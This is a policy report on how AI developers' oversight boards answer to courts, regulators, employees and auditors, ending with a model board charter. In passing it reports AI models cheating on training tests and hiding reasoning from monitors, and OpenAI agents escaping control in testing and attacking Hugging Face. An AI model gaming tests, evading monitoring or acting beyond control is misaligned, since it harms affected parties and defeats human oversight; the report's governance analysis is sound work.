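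These accounts are mostly anonymous, but other evidence shows that such models exist. METR's study included three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had seen. OpenAI has described an internal model more capable than Astra.

Keeping a model internal guards against some dangers, since criminals can't use a model they can't reach. But the staff quoted by Axios worried that advanced models learn to cheat on their training tests and to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, and a model can do both even if it has no customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

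Internal use is also valuable enough that a company may want to keep it out of a board's control. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. A company could avoid the review by not releasing a model, and still use that model to build the next one.

DeepMind's reported wording was better on this point than most later rules because it referred to AGI's creation, not its release. OpenAI's committee has its clearest power over releases. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's second set of rules, its "frontier compliance framework", has no binding provisions on internal deployment. A rule could cover the period before release by taking effect when a training run ends, or when staff first let a model work on the company's own code. The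 company's computers record both events, so an outside auditor could check them.

### Powers that always apply

The simplest way to avoid disputes over whether a trigger has been met is to have no trigger. As described on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's power to elect most of the directors does not depend on how capable AI has become, so the trustees can replace a director whether or not anyone thinks AGI exists. The trust did have to wait for that majority, but the wait depended on dates and fundraising totals, which are hard to dispute.

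The weakness of a standing power is that nobody has to use it. Trustees who can act at any time may never decide that the situation is serious enough, especially if each new model is only slightly better than the last. A threshold helps by setting a point at which they have to consider whether to act.

It therefore makes sense to give a board its powers from the start and use thresholds only to make it meet. When a measurement approached a threshold, the company would have to send the board the evidence, and the board would have to vote on whether to act. A late finding would still be harmful, but the board could use its powers in the meantime. Anthropic's trustees are already close to this position. They can ask for the forecasts behind the November finding, subject to the company's exceptions, and they can replace directors who ignore them.

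## To whom do these boards answer?

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who ignore them, but a trustee who neglects the job is at much less risk of being replaced, because the other trustees decide each year whether to keep that trustee. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires a forum that can question a body and judge its answers, and the body may face consequences. The four best-known oversight bodies differ a lot in whether they have such a forum.

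| Body | Owed an explanation | Can question it | Can impose consequences | Facts outsiders have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Ethics Board | Not published | Google and DeepMind, presumably | Google, as DeepMind's owner | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google's management | Google's management and Alphabet's directors | Google's management | The leaders' names and an outline of their roles |
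| Anthropic's trust | Nobody outside the trust, as a regular duty | Other trustees, and in court Anthropic and some stockholders | Other trustees, the courts, or a large enough group of stockholders | The trust agreement, the trustees' names and the directors they chose |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation's board | The board, attorneys general and the courts | The board, and attorneys general through the courts | The members' names and two formal delays |

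Google DeepMind's councils are more accountable than they look, because Sundar Pichai can ask Shane Legg to justify a recommendation and can replace him if the answer is poor. But Pichai also runs the company that wants to release the model, so the councils answer to the organisation they are supposed to check. The Ethics Board had a worse version of this problem, because its purpose was reportedly to restrain Google.

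### Courts, shareholders and public registers

British companies must register their directors' names at Companies House, where anyone can look them up. Delaware companies list theirs in an annual report to the state, and American charities name their board members in public tax returns.

The Ethics Board reportedly drew its power from a private agreement, and sitting on such a panel does not make someone a company director. No public register covered its members, so DeepMind could keep their names secret without breaking any obvious disclosure rule. The company's directors were on the public register the whole time. Since 2016 British companies have also had to register anyone with significant control over them, but a panel with power over a single future technology would probably fall outside that rule.

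Knowing the names is not much use in court without standing, the legal right to bring a case. Anthropic's listing made it much easier for stockholders to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. They used to need shares worth about $30 billion at the offering price, and now they need only $2 million worth, or roughly 24,000 shares. But an investor who thinks Anthropic is too cautious has the same right to sue, and the right covers the directors, not the trustees.

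People who own no shares need another way to hold these boards to account. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI developers in San Francisco. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed Not For Private Gain's critical assessment of OpenAI. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to, so the nonprofits may have standing to sue. They named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but not Anthropic's trust.

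Lawsuits can also produce facts for everyone else, as Musk's did when Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, testified about its delays.

### Attorneys general

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice takes these to be "all of humanity". Anthropic's trust does not provide humanity with a comparable legal representative.

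California negotiated more detailed terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a weakening of its own power over directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available for meetings twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

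These terms suit a merger better than a dangerous model. The Foundation pays for experts only when they review a transaction that requires notice, so the clause wouldn't cover an inquiry into a failed safety test. The safety committee doesn't have to be available for meetings, although the attorney general must be told in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often the meetings take place or what they cover.

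California also has more than one interest to protect. According to the memorandum, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year. OpenAI's first promise in the document is to keep both headquarters in California.

The relationship became much less friendly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued both the company and the Foundation on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents.

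In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company spokesperson replied, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet decided the case. If Bonta is right, an official with quarterly meetings and subpoena power couldn't get a full list of incidents. The safety committee may have obtained one, but outsiders don't know whether its chair has seen it.

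The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both of which the state could also use against a company with no nonprofit parent. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum compared with the Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion in the company. Courts can count each misled customer separately, so the total could be far larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than any fine. The Foundation's directors may also have to explain under oath what the safety committee knew, and none of the other three bodies is known to have faced similar questioning.

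Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served a subpoena, a year after it approved the restructuring. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Few of these offices have much experience of frontier AI. Bonta's office is developing its own experts through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

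### What a listing makes public

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish its charter, bylaws and important contracts, describe its directors, and disclose large deals with insiders. Anthropic's trust agreement became public this way after three years.

OpenAI may be next. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that the company had filed confidentially for a share offering that June. OpenAI can keep its drafts private while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews them, but must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. The unpublished contract that gives the safety committee its approval right would probably count as important, because it lets the committee delay the company's main products. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that this right, and the Foundation's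 power over directors, will survive the offering.

Sam Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page that draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit. The page also lists Adam D'Angelo, one of the safety committee's original members, as a shareholder in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. A chipmaker benefits when its customer trains more models, so such a holding is a conflict of interest that outsiders would want to know about. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's dealings. Once OpenAI is listed, it will have to report significant insider deals every year, whether or not anyone sues.

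A director of a listed company can also make a disagreement public by resigning over it. If the disagreement is about how management runs the company, the company normally has to describe it within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote on the subject. This rule covers the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects, but not the trustees. After an OpenAI listing, Kolter and Paul Christiano, who have the clearest duty to worry about safety, could resign in protest without the company having to explain why, because they sit only on the Foundation's board.

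Securities law exists to protect investors, so the usual test is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. A near miss in the laboratory that cost the company nothing might fail that test even if it frightened everyone who saw it.

### AI law in California, New York and Europe

The newest rules apply specifically to AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

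| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but the EU has had power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026 |
| Internal governance | The developer describes it in a published framework | Much the same | The developer gives a board committee or independent body the job of overseeing risk |
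| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

None of the three requires a company to publish the names of an oversight body's members. A developer could probably satisfy SB 53 with an honest description of a secret board. The European code, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, goes furthest on governance. But signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.

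SB 53 covers some of what happens before release by requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI has since asked California's governor to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

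A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises can lead them to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the company's older Preparedness Framework, because it mostly leaves out internal use and provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests. OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for violating the new framework. It kept the older one, but by September that document had gone 17 months without an update and still didn't mention the safety committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI also risks legal trouble if it ignores the older framework, since Bonta's suit accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies.

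National rules require less. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House in late September promising "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by neglecting the controls it promised.

### Employees and the October letter

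Staff often learn about a problem long before a regulator does. SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to deal with it. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. At OpenAI the reports should reach Kolter, because the memorandum entitles him to whatever the company's board regularly receives. Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent right that outsiders know of, and would have to ask for the reports.

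The law's list of protected contacts doesn't include outside evaluators. This mattered around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and colleagues then wrote to the safety committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that these groups were responsible for overseeing safety.

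Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He was told that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's case instead involved an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked OpenAI to remove her access, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

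In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to stop making its models harder to monitor and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. They also wanted clear rules on how staff could work with outside organisations, because they believed their dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

The next day, OpenAI's research leaders publicly denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns and said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They didn't specify the breach.

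Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers naturally described their own conduct favorably, and the company, under investigation in several states, had good reason to deny punishing people for talking. Both accounts could be partly true. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so the researchers might have broken a rule they thought they were following.

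It is more troubling that the researchers wrote to the overseers but the public answer came from the managers. There is no public sign that the safety committee looked into the dismissals. It had a strong reason to, because staff who believe OpenAI dismissed their colleagues for talking to METR may well tell the committee less.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR would be one of four outside groups working inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

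Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can question a company and judge its answers, but it has to rely on others to act. Relying on others has become a bit easier at Anthropic since the listing, because a company takes a legal risk if what it tells investors contradicts a published outside assessment.

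The evaluators mainly study models and the company's safety practices. No embedded evaluator is known to have published an assessment of whether the trustees or the safety committee asked good questions.

### The case for insulation

A designer of one of these boards could fairly object that making it answer to more people would ruin it. Anthropic gave its trustees no stock and let them choose their own successors so that investors couldn't pressure them. If stockholders could dismiss a trustee for supporting a costly delay, the trustees would soon behave like ordinary directors.

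Public officials bring their own pressures. Most state attorneys general have to win elections, and the FTC's commissioners are appointed by a president who has resisted calls to slow AI down. In autumn 2026 the investigators mostly wanted to know why OpenAI hadn't been more careful, but officials could send similar subpoenas to a committee that had halted a model the government wanted. Investors can also calculate how much money a six-month delay cost them, but nobody knows whether the delay prevented an accident that would have killed them.

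The Alabama Attorney General's (2026) subpoena to OpenAI is an example of scrutiny that could backfire. It also covers the Foundation and board members. One of its 16 requests is for the name of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*. The state may only be looking for witnesses, but employees who know that a complaint could put their name in a government file have a reason to keep quiet, and then the safety committee wouldn't hear about the problem either.

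These are good reasons not to let outsiders dismiss members over a decision they dislike, but much weaker reasons for letting members avoid explaining their decisions afterwards. Federal judges in the United States serve for life, yet they still publish opinions that anyone can criticise and a higher court can overturn.

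## How could a board keep some secrets and still be accountable?

Judges discuss a case in private and then publish their reasons. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, works similarly. It publishes its members' names and its written decisions, including any dissent, but a panel of five considers each case in private. The Oversight Board (2025) states in its bylaws that it keeps the panel's membership secret for members' safety. A board overseeing AI could copy much of this, although a wrong decision about an advanced AI system is far harder to undo than one about a Facebook post.

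### Five design choices

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out detailed options for a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They don't recommend a single design, because they think most of the choices depend on the company.

A board could advise the directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages them, interpret its ethical principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. In each role it adds a layer of protection, but it may also weaken the other layers. For example, a safety team that expects the board to catch mistakes may check its own work less carefully.

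The choice of legal structure is a trade-off between independence and knowledge of the company. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask, but management can close the board whenever it likes. An external board is more independent and can bind the company by contract, but it takes longer to learn what is going on. But Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out that a company that ignores the board faces, at worst, liability for breaking the contract, and a developer worth over a trillion dollars might decide to pay.

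A board is probably more independent if it chooses its own new members. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be how the member decided a case. Part-time members are easier to recruit but have less time to study a complicated model. Axon paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, and the board held two official meetings a year. Two meetings are enough for general advice but not for close scrutiny of a model.

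A board with a very high quorum may never reach a decision, and one that meets only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency. The board's funding should come several years in advance so that the company can't threaten to withhold it. The board should also gather information from several sources, since a company can bury an important fact in a long document.

The framework does not specify who would oversee a powerful board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest a central organisation that watches several companies' boards, but this mostly shifts the problem to who would oversee that organisation.

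### What experts wanted and what companies wrote down

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, and 51 replied. Among those who answered each question, 81% agreed that developers should have a risk committee on the board of directors, 86% that they should have an internal audit team, and 87% that they should have outside audits of their governance.

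These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the average statement got 85% agreement. The researchers suspect that the statements' abstract wording made it easy to agree. Someone who supports audits in principle might still object to letting an auditor read last month's minutes. None of the statements addressed whether an oversight body could keep its members' names secret.

Companies were slow to write this advice into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve developers' published safety policies and found a board-level role in overseeing risk in only three. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on this measure and Anthropic scored 25%. The other nine scored 10% or less. Some companies may do more than they publish, and Anthropic's directors had a safety and risk committee by October 2026.

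### Auditors

Most listed companies have an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the directors instead of the managers it is checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and logs), and of governance. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, because a company changes its decision-makers less often than its models.

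But a governance audit can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency, which had policies for handling security incidents but failed to fix a known weakness that hackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who read only the policies might well have been satisfied. An auditor of an AI board would therefore need to compare the board's minutes with the test results and check that the members saw any worrying results.

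Outsiders are more likely to believe an auditor who doesn't work for the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors secure access to governance records and staff as well as models. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while directors, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues think the top two aren't feasible yet.

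*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests giving a government-led AGI project a dedicated inspector general, the type of internal watchdog that American federal agencies already have.

An auditor can check whether a board followed its procedures much more easily than whether it made good decisions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates compliance, whether a company follows its safety policy, from adequacy, whether the policy is good enough. A compliance audit of a board would establish whether the members declared their interests, received the test results and voted on time. Whether they voted wisely is a question of adequacy, so a board could pass every compliance audit and still approve a disastrous release. The audit could also become a ritual. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) mentions an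 old worry about financial auditing, that being seen to be audited can matter more to an organisation than what the auditors do.

### Six partial disclosures

An audit is one of several ways to limit secrecy without opening the meetings to the public.

| Measure | Reason for secrecy it respects | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish names but not deliberations | Candour and technical secrets | Outsiders can check members' expertise and interests |
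| Publish names after a delay | Time to learn, and freedom from early pressure | Outsiders can eventually judge the appointments |
| Lodge names and interests with a regulator | Members' safety | Somebody outside the company can look for conflicts |
| Publish decisions and vote counts | Technical secrets and most of the members' candour | Outsiders learn whether the board ever refuses anything |
| Confirm each year that the board met | All of them | Outsiders know that the board is active |
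| Let an outside auditor inspect the records | Technical secrets and most of the members' candour | Somebody independent checks that the board followed its rules |

Publishing names but not deliberations is the best default, because it answers every common argument for secrecy except those about pressure and personal safety.

Publishing them late is much less useful. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models were coming out about every 110 days. At that pace, a member with a hidden conflict could vote on three models before a one-year delay ended. A delay of a month or two might be reasonable for a new board that needs time to prepare.

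British charities show how a board can give trustees' names to a regulator without publishing them. The public register normally lists trustees, but the Charity Commission can agree to withhold a name. According to the government guidance *Addresses and trustee names in your charity's public details*, the charity's annual report must then list that person as a "Trustee with a dispensation", so readers can see that a name is missing. The commission reviews dispensations for individuals every year and those for whole boards every five years, according to the law firm Cripps. The Scottish Charity Regulator's *Apply for an exemption from publication of trustee details* describes a similar system for Scotland from early 2026.

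The commission also uses the power briefly when there is a real threat. It removed some trustees' details for two weeks during the riots of summer 2024, and in August 2025 it took down the names of trustees at several refugee charities after a far-right influencer named the charities in a broadcast (Charity Commission's *Getting consent for charity changes* (2025)). Outsiders can still learn which charities have entirely hidden boards. After the commission refused to provide a list, Britain's information regulator ordered it to release one covering every type of charity except charitable companies (ICO's *Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2024)).

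An AI developer could confidentially give the names of its board members to California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office. This would help only if someone there checked the names against lists of the developer's shareholders and suppliers for conflicts of interest.

If the members' names are public, a unanimous vote count reveals how everyone voted. A board could avoid this by publishing its counts once a year without matching them to particular models. For example, reporting nine votes, two of them split four to three, would show how often the board was closely divided but reveal very little about any member.

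The annual confirmation takes almost no effort, and it would have answered one of the questions that DeepMind refused to answer about its Ethics Board. It should include figures even when they are zero, such as the number of the board's requests for information that the company refused, so that outsiders don't have to guess what a missing figure means.

### A one-page charter

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding, published reasons, and staggered terms that end early only for cause. They criticise Anthropic's trust for its one-year terms and for an agreement that was then private. Both sit on the Oversight Board, so they have reason to favour its design, but their list is sensible. The example below applies most of it to a seven-member board at an imaginary Delaware developer, though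 the exact numbers are open to argument.

1. Power and trigger. This charter is part of the company's certificate of incorporation. The company must tell the board about every new model and may not release one without the board's approval. "Release" includes general use by the company's own staff. The board may exempt minor models.
2. Appointment. A committee with no company employees chooses the first seven members. After that, members fill each vacancy within 90 days from public nominations. The company may comment on candidates but not reject them. Terms are staggered and last three years, with a limit of two.
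3. Removal. Four of the other six members may remove a colleague for breaking the rules on conflicts or confidentiality, or for missing three meetings in a row, but never for a vote.
4. Conflicts. Members hold no stake in the company, its competitors, or its major suppliers and customers. They publish their other jobs and sources of income every year, and step aside from decisions that affect them.
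5. Quorum and voting. Five members make a quorum. A release needs four votes in favour, however many members attend.
6. Deadlines. The board votes within 21 days of receiving the full test results, and may extend this once by 14 days. If it misses the deadline, the model stays unreleased and the board must explain the delay publicly. Any two members may suspend a released model for 72 hours while the board meets.
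7. Information. The board receives all the safety information that the company's directors receive, and may question any employee in private. It hires its own staff. The company keeps five years of the board's budget in an irrevocable trust and tops it up every year.
8. Disclosure. The board publishes its members' names on appointment. If a member faces a credible threat, a regulator may hold the name instead, for one year at a time. The board publishes each decision and its reasons within a week, or within 90 days if an announcement would help an attacker. An annual report gives meetings, attendance, vote counts and refused requests for information. An outside auditor inspects the minutes every year and publishes a finding.
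9. Changes. An independent trustee holds a special share in the company. Changing this charter requires the consent of the trustee and of five board members, after 60 days' public notice. The same rule covers a merger, or a transfer of models to another company.

The first clause covers every new model from the start, which avoids arguments about whether AGI has arrived. It also covers internal use, for which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes giving a separate board the final decision. Putting the charter in the certificate of incorporation should make the board's power harder to ignore than if it were only promised in a contract.

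### Empty seats

The voting rule matters more than it seems to. Suppose a board has seven members and, as in the earlier five-member example, each judges a model correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If all seven are present, it makes no difference whether a release needs four votes in favour or goes ahead unless four members vote against it, but if two are absent, the difference is very large.

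| Attendance and rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of releasing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Seven attend, either rule | 87% | 87% |
| Five attend, release needs four votes in favour | 97% | 53% |
| Five attend, release goes ahead unless four vote against | 53% | 97% |

If releases went ahead by default, a company in a hurry would benefit from vacancies and could be slow to help fill them. The charter instead gives the company a reason to want all seven members present. The drawback is that a thinly attended board would hold up nearly half of all safe models, at least until the other members came back. A member who steps aside over a conflict also in effect votes against release, so a real charter should probably provide for substitutes.

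The deadline works on the same principle. OpenAI has proposed mandatory federal testing before release, but its plan would let a developer go ahead if the government's evaluators didn't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a rule binds companies only to the extent that the evaluators can keep up. The charter, by contrast, gives the company a reason to want a well-staffed board.

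### Cost and slowness

Facebook (now Meta) put $130 million in trust to run the Oversight Board for six years, according to Lawfare, or about $22 million a year for a board that decides individual cases and has a full-time staff. An AI board with seven members might need less, though technical experts are expensive. Anthropic could easily afford this after its listing, but a start-up with 50 employees couldn't, so the charter makes sense only for the largest developers.

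Delay would cost much more than salaries. A three-week wait could let a competitor release first, and the full 35 days would be worse. But Google itself has proposed that a national body review models up to 30 days before release (Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*), so a wait of this length isn't outlandish. A company could shorten the wait by sending the board its test results as they came in.

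The Oversight Board's process would be too slow to copy directly. The board aims to decide ordinary cases within 90 days and allows up to 30 for urgent ones. Audits are slow too. Even a rapid internal review takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues. The auditor in the charter therefore checks the board's work afterwards and has no part in approving a release.

### Capture

A company could also try to appoint allies to the board. If two of the seven members always voted for release and the other five judged as well as before, the full board would stop a dangerous model only 53% of the time, down from 87%. With three such members, the figure falls to 24%. A larger board helps a little, since two such members on a five-member board would lower the figure to 34%, but it doesn't replace choosing good people. Lawfare calls the choice of who sits on the governing board perhaps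 the most consequential one in designing a self-regulatory body for AI.

The charter keeps the company out of appointments from the start, whereas Meta helped pick the Oversight Board's first members and withdrew from the process later, according to the Oversight Board's update on its membership. But a board that chooses its own members can drift even without company influence, because people tend to appoint people like themselves. Public nominations and term limits reduce this problem without removing it. A self-selecting board might also become so cautious that it never approves anything, and the company would have no way to replace it. Protecting members from dismissal over their votes creates this risk, which some developers would reasonably refuse to accept.

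### The owner's power to rewrite the rules

*AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that an external board may fail if others can disband it or overrule its decisions. The Oversight Board is fairly well protected against this because its charter can change only if Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board itself agree (Oversight Board (2023)).

The board's funding is less secure. Meta can't take back money it has given, but it initially promised at least six years of funding and decides what to give after that. A company that can't abolish a board may still be able to wait until its money runs out. Topping up the trust every year makes this harder, because a company that stopped paying would reveal its intentions five years before the money was gone.

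No charter can guarantee that a company will obey when the stakes are high. Yoshino and Lemos report that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and that Meta has fully or partly adopted roughly 75% of its 300-plus recommendations, by the board's own count. This is encouraging, but Meta loses very little by restoring a post, while a developer might lose billions by shelving its best model. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers, mainly because it would reduce their own power. A developer is most likely to agree to one early on, before it has a model it badly wants to release.
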